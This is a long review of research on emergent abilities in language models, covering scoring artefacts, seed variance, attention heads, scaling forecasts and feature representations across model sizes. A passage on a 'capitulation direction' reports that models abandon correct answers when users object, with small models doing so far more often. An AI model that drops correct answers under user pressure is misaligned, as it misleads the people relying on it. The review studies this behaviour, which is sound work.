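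The standard example of a sudden ability is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without a redesign of either, once it was scaled from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

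Parameter count alone can't determine when these abilities appear, because the size at which they appeared varied between model families. GPT-3 began to manage simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla clearly beat guessing at 70 billion parameters and Gopher only at 280 billion, although the two had similar amounts of training compute.

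### Scores that jump by themselves

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the model gets a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, it earns the point with probability $p^{10}$.

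| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first two columns change steadily, while the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from 11% to 60%. If the loss per token is $\ell$, the chance of a right token is $e^{-\ell}$, and the chance of $n$ right tokens is $e^{-n\ell}$. So when loss falls smoothly with model size, the score rises later and more steeply for longer answers.

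The addition scores fit this pattern. If the answers had three digits, each right or wrong independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy would then rise fairly evenly with the logarithm of model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, instead of counting only fully correct answers, the sudden improvement disappeared. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test with a hundred questions. The four models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest was 26 times the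 size of the next largest, so the improvement can only loosely be called smooth, but the results can be explained without a jump.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss on the right answer was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. They thought scoring couldn't be the whole explanation, because sudden gains also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers to get exactly right. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since a model gets credit only when it ranks the right answer first. Suppose the probability that a model gives to the right answer of a yes-or-no question rises from 0.40 to 0.48 to 0.56 over three sizes. Its score is 0 at the first two sizes and 1 at the third, while the squared gap between that probability and 1 shrinks steadily from 0.36 to 0.27 to 0.19. When Schaeffer and colleagues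 used this squared gap to rescore LaMDA on tasks where it had seemed to gain abilities suddenly, those jumps disappeared too.

Researchers have also produced apparent jumps by changing how they measure performance. The error of autoencoders that compress photographs falls smoothly as the hidden layer widens. Counting only the photographs whose error is below a chosen cutoff makes the same results look like an ability that appears suddenly.

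Over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, used exact match or multiple-choice marking. The other 8% appeared under different metrics, but simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that other common metrics also exaggerate small improvements. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in treating that 8% as abilities that remain sudden under better metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that all emergent abilities are mirages, however, and the better evidence for real ones comes from experiments that used continuous scores from the start.

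Smooth improvement in a score also wouldn't rule out a sudden change in what a model tracks, as with the coarse and fine schemes. Krakauer and colleagues object to the whole dispute on related grounds. They argue that emergence in physics and biology means a system has reorganised so that a new, simpler description predicts its behaviour, and that this needn't involve a jump. They therefore think a claim of emergence in a language model needs evidence of new internal representations as well as a high score.

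### Two kinds of run

Almost every published curve of ability against model size uses one training run per size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small transformers many times at each size, using 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting. The addition networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, with position markers and reversed answers to make the task easier, then tested on adding 40-digit numbers. The counting networks were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested on producing sequences of 60.

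At many sizes, the scores were bimodal even though the networks had the same training data. One cluster of networks failed almost completely at the new length, and the other mostly succeeded.

For example, suppose that every run scores either 0 or 90%, and that the chance of scoring 90% is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at four increasing model sizes. The mean score rises evenly from 18% to 72%, while the most common score is 0 at the first two sizes and 90% at the last two. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 54% chance of seeing the score jump once from 0 to 90% and stay there, with luck determining the size at which it jumps, and a 39% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as size increases.

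Zhao and colleagues could pick out seeds that gave sudden improvement and others that gave a nearly straight line. But the same seed produces unrelated starting points in networks of different sizes, because their shapes differ. Each "curve for one seed" is therefore effectively a series of separate draws.

The results still clustered when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test problems. This score is a continuous function of the network's probabilities, so it can't split similar networks into two groups, which means the scoring didn't create the clusters. The clusters were less distinct for counting than for addition.

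Wei and colleagues' idea of a critical size was also partly right. Very small networks never succeeded, and successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied the width. On the counting task, one-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on but failed at longer ones, however wide they were. Past the minimum size, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually. Networks had to be well above the minimum before most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

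Even if none of 200 runs succeeds, the true chance of success could be as high as about 1.5%.

Adding capacity didn't always make a run more likely to succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks at a fixed depth, the mean score fell and then recovered. Successful runs scored higher as width increased, so the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success.

They then looked for the same clusters in real language models. Training hundreds of these from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models, randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times per mixture for the model with 0.5 billion parameters. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and the other reached at least 25%,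 the score for guessing. With more than 20% MMLU questions, every run scored around the guessing level or better. The loss on MMLU answers was also bimodal, while the loss on the training text formed a single smooth peak.

A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model isn't giving one of the four options. The clusters therefore mainly reflect whether a model learned to answer in the right format. Knowledge of the subjects affected scores only within the upper cluster. The comparison between model sizes is weaker still. At 10% MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never fell into the lower cluster, but it went through its training data five times and the smaller model only twice.

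A grammar experiment tests more directly which features a network tracks. English speakers turn "the cat that doesn't purr does bite" into a question by moving the main verb's auxiliary, which gives "does the cat that doesn't purr bite?" A network could instead move the first auxiliary, which gives "doesn't the cat that purr does bite?" Zhao and colleagues trained networks on questions where both rules give the same answer, along with other sentences that favoured the grammatical rule to varying degrees. They then tested networks from 80 random seeds per setting on sentences where the rules give different answers.

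With three layers, the networks scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%. Extra depth therefore made the networks follow one rule consistently instead of mixing the two, though some followed the wrong one. Both rules fit every training question equally well, so which one a network learns depends partly on the seed. Someone who trained only one network of each depth might see the score rise from 70% to 100% or fall to 0%.

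### What the successful runs have found

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models at the moment an ability arrives. They used Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of a 143,000-step run. They tested four simple abilities:

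- copying a sequence that appeared earlier in the text
- finishing a word that had occurred before
- continuing a numbered list
- working out that if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something away, the recipient is Mary.

Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, but every model with 160 or 410 million parameters did, and the larger models generally learned earlier. The probability that a model gave to the correct token often stayed low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, less than 1% of the run apart. Exact-match scoring can't explain this jump, because probability is a continuous score.

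Each attention head distributes weight over the earlier tokens. During the rise, some heads went from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on a few tokens. When a model learned to copy, one head began attending to the previous token and another to the token due to be repeated. In the example with Mary and John, one head had much of its weight on "John" and moved most of that weight to "Mary".

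To test whether these patterns cause the ability, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint without it, but forced selected heads to use their attention patterns from the next checkpoint. Patching up to 16 heads this way recovered most of the improvement. Evidently, the rest of the earlier model could already use the right information once these heads attended to the right parts of the prompt. Patching a single head wasn't enough, since the ability depends on several heads working together.

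The experiment covered only small models and elementary abilities, and each main test used a single prompt. Different prompts for the same ability became solvable at different times. For pairs of copying prompts, the sets of 16 most important heads overlapped by 23% on average (as a share of all the heads in either set), compared with 5% for random sets. This suggests that copying prompts share some mechanisms, but not that a single change enables copying in every context.

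Artificial tasks helped to show why the right pattern is hard to find. In one, each output bit depended on a few of 16 input bits, and the network had to discover which ones. Its total loss fell in steps, one each time the network found the right inputs for an output bit. In another, each cell in a row depended only on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Networks learned this easily for short rows but made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the rows had 512 cells. Nudging them towards the right attention pattern shortened the initial plateau to about 100 steps. The networks that failed therefore had enough capacity to represent the solution but lacked a quick way of finding it.

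Extra attention heads improved learning on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so more heads give more chances of finding the pattern. If one head is enough and each has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of $H$ heads succeeds is $1 - 0.95^H$, which is 34% for 8 heads, 56% for 16 and 81% for 32. An ability that a model gains either fully or not at all would then become gradually more likely with size, as in the experiments with many seeds. The real case is harder because several heads have to find complementary patterns.

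Adding other kinds of parameters didn't always help. Networks with one layer reliably solved the task with hidden input bits, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

If abilities arrive suddenly, something has to explain why the overall loss of language models still falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete skills, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful skills first.

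Suppose the $k$-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is positive. A network with the first $n$ skills still pays for all the others, so its avoidable loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every skill takes up the same amount of capacity, the number of skills $n$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the loss falls as a power of model size. Each new skill removes about $\alpha/n$ of the avoidable loss. With $\alpha = 1$ and 100 skills, the next skill reduces it by about 1%. That change is too small to notice on a graph of the total loss, even though the model goes from lacking the skill to having it completely.

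The model predicts sudden gains without any switching between features. As in Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues' simplified network, a larger network has every skill of a smaller one plus some rarer ones. A task that needs three skills becomes possible only when the network is large enough to have the rarest of them, so an ability that depends on complementary features can appear long after most of its parts.

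Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, demonstrated the smoothing directly over training time. They trained a network on 64 small logic tasks that occurred with different frequencies. The loss on each task fell sharply at a different time, generally earlier for more frequent tasks. The transition in the overall loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's.

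They also revised the rule for the order in which a network learns skills, ranking each skill by its frequency divided by its difficulty given what the network already knows, since learning one skill can make another easier. A skill that is needed in 0.4% of examples and has a difficulty of 2 would therefore come before one that is needed in 1% and has a difficulty of 10. When Minniti and colleagues changed how often a network practised a combined task relative to its component, the usual order reversed, and the network mostly learned the combined task first instead of building it from the component.

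Outside such tasks, support for the quantisation model is mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it accurately predicts how fast loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that those identified often don't match any skill a person would recognise, and that the model treats skills as independent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the idea to derive that both capacity and the amount of distinct text limit how many skills a model can learn, since rereading the same text adds no new rare skills.

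Skills may also be less discrete than the name suggests. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives similar curves from a theory in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually learned internal features that had no visible effect on their performance, then suddenly mastered the whole task. The networks saw each example only once, so they had no memorising phase like the one in grokking.

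### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

If sudden gains come from scoring or from a smooth change in odds, researchers should be able to forecast them. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts one such forecast from 2023, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate, which shows progress while the rate is still tiny. Results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly.

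*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two other ways of detecting an ability early. One method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers until one is correct, so it can measure a success rate of one in 100,000 where an ordinary test would record zero. Snell and colleagues (2024) instead trained small models further on the task. This made the ability appear in smaller models, and they used how far it shifted to predict the model size at which it would appear without the extra training. Their result also suggests that some small models lack an ability because their training data contains few relevant examples, not because they lack the capacity for it.

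Forecasts of the overall loss are much more reliable than forecasts of particular abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. Part of the difficulty is that small models are harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They found no usable trend after trying 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size, a clear but imprecise trend after 64, and an accurate one only after 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A large model with ordinary settings can therefore beat a badly tuned small one by more than its size explains, which may look like a break in the trend.

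Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. But in the experiments with many seeds, the training losses of the reinitialised Qwen models formed a single peak while their MMLU scores formed two clusters, so loss may predict the average ability of many runs without predicting the ability of a particular run.

Further training after the main run adds more variation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can bring out abilities that a model already had but didn't show, so models with similar compute end up with very different scores. For each amount of compute, the study estimates a high boundary that only the best models reach, rather than predicting one score. This is sensible for anyone worried about what a model could do, but because the boundary is drawn from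 existing models, it can't include a skill that none of them has.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The three explanations of sudden abilities make different predictions about experiments that a single curve can't settle.

| Explanation | Many runs at one size | Continuous score | More practice for a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed size threshold | all fail below it, all succeed above | still jumps | no effect |
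| An artefact of scoring | similar scores | smooth | gradual improvement |
| Changing odds of success | two clusters | clusters remain | success becomes more likely |

So far, the scoring explanation is enough to account for the GPT-3 arithmetic results. The experiments on longer sums, counting and grammar favour the explanation that the odds of success change with model size, with success absent or very rare below some minimum size. A fixed threshold at the size where an ability first appeared in a published model is the hardest of the three explanations to defend, because Snell and colleagues moved the threshold by further training and because networks of the same size can differ in whether they acquire the ability. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies, the thresholds didn't come from scoring, but repeated runs didn't split into two clusters either, which points to another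 pattern.

Nobody has trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from hundreds of random seeds, so there is only indirect evidence that the odds of a model learning an ability change at that size. Researchers can rescore old outputs with little compute, but measuring those odds directly would require many new training runs.

The quantisation model is compatible with changing odds if chance affects when a network learns each skill. It is harder to reconcile with the counting networks that became less likely to succeed as they got wider, since under this model a larger network keeps every skill of a smaller one. The grammar results are also a problem for it, because some six-layer networks scored 0 on sentences that three-layer networks got right about 70% of the time. Those six-layer networks had learned to rely on word order and ignored sentence structure.

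## Do larger models represent different features?

Zhao and colleagues could identify which grammatical rule a network followed because they had written sentences for which the two rules give different answers. No such test exists for most of what a language model might track, so researchers also compare the internal activity of models of different sizes. In this section, capacity means parameter count, except when it refers to the size of a measuring tool. Most of the evidence shows only what information a model carries, and few of the studies also check whether the model uses it.

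Researchers have three main tools. They can use a probe to test for a feature they have already thought of. They can use a similarity measure to check whether two models treat the same inputs as alike, without naming any feature. They can also look for features that nobody has named by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of candidate features.

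### Space, time and truth

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people, artworks and news headlines. They then fitted linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and the date associated with each person, artwork or headline. The table gives the share of variation the probes explained for names they hadn't been fitted on.

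| Names | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Larger models represented every feature more clearly, and no feature was present only in the larger models. Six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed the same trend but represented the features less clearly overall, probably because they were trained on far less text.

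A probe for latitude could succeed even if the model has no map, by adding up features such as "is in France" and "is in Peru". If small models had only these country labels and large ones had a map, leaving a country out of the probe's training data should raise the probe's error less in the large ones. The error rose by about the same amount in all three models. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it went from 0.071 to 0.170 in the smallest model and from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest.

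The most detailed size curve is for truth. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the US military someone served in. They trained probes on seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with up to a million labelled examples each. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a million labels, the shortfall from 1 fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest, close to the curve

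$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling removes about 14% of the error. No model was more than 0.012 from the curve, which leaves little room for a jump. Four other model families also fitted curves of this kind, though one of them had only two sizes, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can always pass through two points.

The number of labels used to train a probe can affect whether there appears to be a threshold. A probe on the smallest Qwen model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best score, and a probe on the largest needed about 240. By Wu and Wei's formula, a probe trained on 1,000 labels would score about 0.56 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.68 at 7 billion and 0.82 at 72 billion. A researcher who required a score of 0.7 would conclude that only the largest model represents truth. With a million labels,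 the formula gives scores of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.94, so all three models would pass.

Probes that score well at every model size may still be detecting different features. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, plotted Llama-2's activity on statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" along the two directions in which it varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was the reverse of the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, the two directions aligned.

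This looks like a change of feature. A model that mainly represents whether the first number is bigger would produce the 13-billion model's plot, because a bigger first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. But these plots show only the directions with the most variation, so the 13-billion model could also represent truth along a direction with less variation.

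A 70-billion-parameter language model seems to have a more general representation of truth than a 13-billion one, but the smaller model already has part of it. Marks and Tegmark found the direction in each model's activity that leads from false to true "larger than" statements, then added it to the activity on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The effect was 0.71 in the smaller model and 0.67 in the larger, where 1 means that the model treats a false statement just like a true one. Both models therefore use something that number comparisons and translations have in common. When they computed the direction from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together, the effect was only 0.26 in the smaller model but 0.66 in the larger. The smaller model's result is what one would expect if its directions for the two kinds of comparison are opposed and partly cancel when averaged.

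The comparison also depends on which layers are examined. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposed in early layers and aligned in later ones. If two models are each examined at only one layer, an apparent difference between them may therefore reflect only how early each forms the same representation.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether truth probes also work on negated statements. They worked on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions. They also worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, as many as in the older and larger Llama-2-13B, so training matters as well as size. Counting topics as passes or failures also makes gradual improvement look like steps. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025),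 which uses a finer measure, reports that probes of whether a model knows a fact improve steadily across Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters.

### Features that seem to arrive at a particular size

Some probe studies report thresholds in model size. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models trivia questions and then objected to their correct answers. They looked for a direction in the models' activity that separated the times a model dropped its answer from the times it kept its answer to the same question. Before collecting data, they set an AUROC of 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction. In the Qwen2.5 family, the score was 0.617 at 3 billion parameters, 0.778 at 7 billion and 0.720 at 14 billion. In the Llama family, it rose gradually to 0.710 at 8 billion.

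They also removed the direction to see whether the models relied on it. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3), or about a quarter. In the 1.5-billion model, whose direction had failed the test, the rate fell by 2.1 points (95% interval −2.1 to 5.9), which could be chance. The intervals overlap so much that the effect may not differ between the two sizes. In the 8-billion Llama model, removing the direction had no detectable effect, even though the direction had passed the test.

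The models' behaviour changed more smoothly with size than the probe scores did. In the smallest Qwen model, user objections turned five correct answers wrong for every wrong answer they corrected. This ratio fell steadily with model size, to 0.7 in the largest. The small models also abandoned correct answers when users objected, so something inside them must have carried the objection through to the answer, even though no single direction captured it.

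*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found what looks like a cleaner threshold, using probes to read from Pythia models which items in a prompt belong together. The probes did little better than guessing at 160 and 410 million parameters, and scored 0.65 to 0.71 at every size from 1 billion up. But they read only one fixed middle layer, so they would miss the pairing in a small model that stored it elsewhere. The result also failed to repeat in OLMo-2 models, where the final score was 2.33 times the guessing rate at 1 billion parameters and only 1.20 times at 7 billion, although the larger model had few checkpoints.

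*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to detect six features, including whether the model is being evaluated and how expert its audience is. The probes' average accuracy was 0.63 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.85 at 14 billion, and almost 1.00 at both 30 and 235 billion. The paper calls this a phase transition, but accuracy could have risen gradually between the first two sizes, which differ by a factor of 23, and it had to level off near the maximum score of 1.00. A model of comparable size from a different family averaged only 0.74.

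These accuracies also come from the best layer of each model. Larger models usually have more layers, so there are more chances for one layer to score high by luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this by probing twelve evenly spaced layers in every model and choosing the best layer on different data from the data used for the final score. In that study, choosing and scoring on the same data would have raised accuracy by at most 0.019, and the increase would not have been consistently larger in deeper models. Researchers still need to check the size of this effect in each study.

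### Do large models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed more broadly that models become more alike as they grow, and that networks trained on different data, even pictures and text, converge on a shared representation of the world. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they listed the ten pictures closest to it in a vision model's activity and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's. They scored similarity as the average share of pictures on the first list whose captions were on the second. Better language models were more similar to vision models, and among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

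Huh and colleagues suggest that capacity is one cause. A large network can express more functions than a small one, so the best representation is more likely to be among them. Two small networks that can't express it may learn different substitutes.

This kind of convergence doesn't imply that representations change gradually as networks grow. If small networks use substitutes and large ones all reach the same optimum, the representation has to change at some size in between, possibly all at once. To learn whether growth preserves features, researchers need to compare a small model with a larger one from the same family.

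The evidence for convergence has also weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many similarity measures rise with width and depth even for unrelated networks. Wider activity offers more chance correlations, and the usual practice of reporting the best-matching pair of layers favours deep models. They corrected for both by shuffling which picture goes with which caption and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

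$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and one popular measure of overall similarity (linear CKA) fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, but the correlation with nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the original link between performance and similarity holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure.

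Even that link depends on how many items the models have to tell apart. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 picture–caption pairs to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With a million pairs, better language models no longer agreed more with vision models, unless the list of neighbours was lengthened in proportion to the collection. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, while in a large one a vision model finds a car in the same pose and a language model finds a caption about the same make. The models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. In the original small collection, agreement also levelled off for recent language models when they were ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests.

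*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a broader form of convergence. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap grew with capacity, as nearest-neighbour agreement did, so the similarity isn't confined to small neighbourhoods. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the trend flattened. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the comparison from what models represent to how they use it. For each word, the study computed the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. It found that a single rotation approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including for vision models.

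Koepke and colleagues also compared pairs of models that take the same kind of input, such as OpenLlama with 3 and 13 billion parameters. These pairs still shared between 35% and 62% of their nearest neighbours in the enlarged collections, which rules out a complete reorganisation between those sizes. The comparison doesn't show that size caused the remaining disagreement, because two 3-billion-parameter models with different seeds would also disagree.

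### A change of shape in legal reasoning

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes the boldest claim of reorganisation, that a larger model represents legal reasoning in a fundamentally different way but mathematical reasoning in the same way. It compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on Supreme Court opinions, school mathematics, graduate-level science and programming problems.

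Anderson's main measure, the global dimension, is the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variation in activity between problems. The local dimension is the same count within a single chain of reasoning. The paper reports the global dimension and the ratio of the two, which together give the local dimension.

| Domain | Global dimension, 8B → 70B | Global ÷ local, 8B → 70B | Implied local dimension, 8B → 70B |
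|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 → 274 | 9.82 → 0.98 | 51 → 280 |
| Mathematics | 501 → 501 | 9.82 → 9.82 | 51 → 51 |
| Science | 237 → 235 | 4.65 → 1.03 | 51 → 228 |
| Code | 115 → 92 | 1.12 → 1.10 | 103 → 84 |

Anderson calls the change in law "crystallization" and describes it as a phase transition. But the repeated values may be artifacts of a limit in the program. A program that computes only the first 500 components, and never reaches 95% of the variation, could easily return 501, and one with a limit of 50 could return 51. If that happened here, the unchanged figure for mathematics means only that both models exceeded the limit. The tenfold drop in the ratio for law would also be unreliable, because most of it comes from the apparent rise in local dimension from 51 to 280.

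Another measure avoids this difficulty. Anderson compared the direction in which activity moves from the end of the question to the end of the answer across all the problems in a domain. On a scale where 1 means every problem moves activity in the same direction, the average for law rose from 0.72 to 0.94. The average for mathematics stayed at about 0.95, but it had little room to rise.

Even a real fall in dimension doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents different features. Ten independent features of equal strength take ten components to reach 95% of the variation. If one of them grows until it accounts for 95% alone, the count falls to one, although the model still represents all ten. The global dimension is also calculated from activity at the last word of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The two models belong to different releases, so they differ in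 more than size. Anderson acknowledges that one can't tell from two sizes whether a transition is sharp or smooth.

### What a larger dictionary reveals

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct way to list features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, in this case the activity of the model under study. Its hidden layer usually has many more units than that activity has dimensions, but only a few units can be active at once. Each active unit adds its own direction to the reconstruction. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and they guess what each direction means from the texts that activate its unit.

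*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same text representations. It matched each entry in the larger dictionary to the closest entry in the smaller one. Some entries appeared in both dictionaries. Others covered only part of what their closest match covered, which researchers call feature splitting. A few had little in common with any entry in the smaller dictionary.

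Suppose a small dictionary has an entry for letters. A larger one has room for rarer things, such as telegrams, and might replace "letter" with "business letter" and "love letter". It could also keep "letter" and add "business letter". The autoencoder could then reconstruct the activity for a business letter with two entries, "letter" and "business", or with a single "business letter" entry whose direction combines both. Because the autoencoder can use only a few entries at once, training tends to favour the single entry. The "letter" entry is then inactive for business letters, which is called feature absorption. A researcher who watched only the "letter" entry might conclude that the model doesn't recognise business letters as letters.

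The language model hasn't changed, because the researcher froze it before training either dictionary. A probe for "letter" would work equally well on the model's activity whichever dictionary the researcher had trained. Adding capacity to a dictionary reorganises the autoencoder, not the language model, so the result isn't evidence of how a language model changes as it grows.

Dictionary size therefore complicates comparisons between models. If researchers use a larger dictionary for a larger model, they may find rarer features that the small model also has but that its smaller dictionary missed. If they use the same size for both, the dictionary may leave out more of the larger model's features. A safer approach is to train dictionaries of several sizes on each model and call a feature missing from the small model only if neither its largest dictionary nor a probe detects it.

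Researchers can match features between models by checking which entries are active on the same text. *Towards Universality* (2024) did this for a Pythia model and a Mamba model, which have different architectures. It paired each Pythia entry with the Mamba entry whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. The method doesn't require models to have the same width, so it would also work for a small and a large model of one family. Such comparisons across sizes seem to be rare, although they would address the question more directly than any similarity score.

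Comparing autoencoder features across model sizes would require a baseline, because autoencoders don't agree even on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that dictionaries differing only in random seed share only some of their entries, and that the shared fraction generally falls as the model or dictionary gets larger. A mismatch that grows with model size could therefore come from the autoencoders alone. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results for two models that turn text into vectors. Between 25% and 57% of dictionary entries had a single unambiguous match in a dictionary trained on different text, compared with at most 15% of principal components. The shared entries are the best candidates for features that belong to the model.

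### How many sizes and seeds?

Suppose a feature's probe score rises smoothly from 10% to 90% of its full rise while the parameter count doubles. If the models are a factor of two apart, at most one falls strictly inside that range, and the change may look like a jump. To guarantee three sizes inside it, neighbouring models must be less than about 26% apart, which would take 20 sizes to cover 1 to 64 billion parameters. Training seven sizes a factor of two apart, then three more inside the gap where the score changes, takes only ten, or thirteen if the change spans two gaps. Even then, a change that falls entirely between two neighbouring sizes could be smooth.

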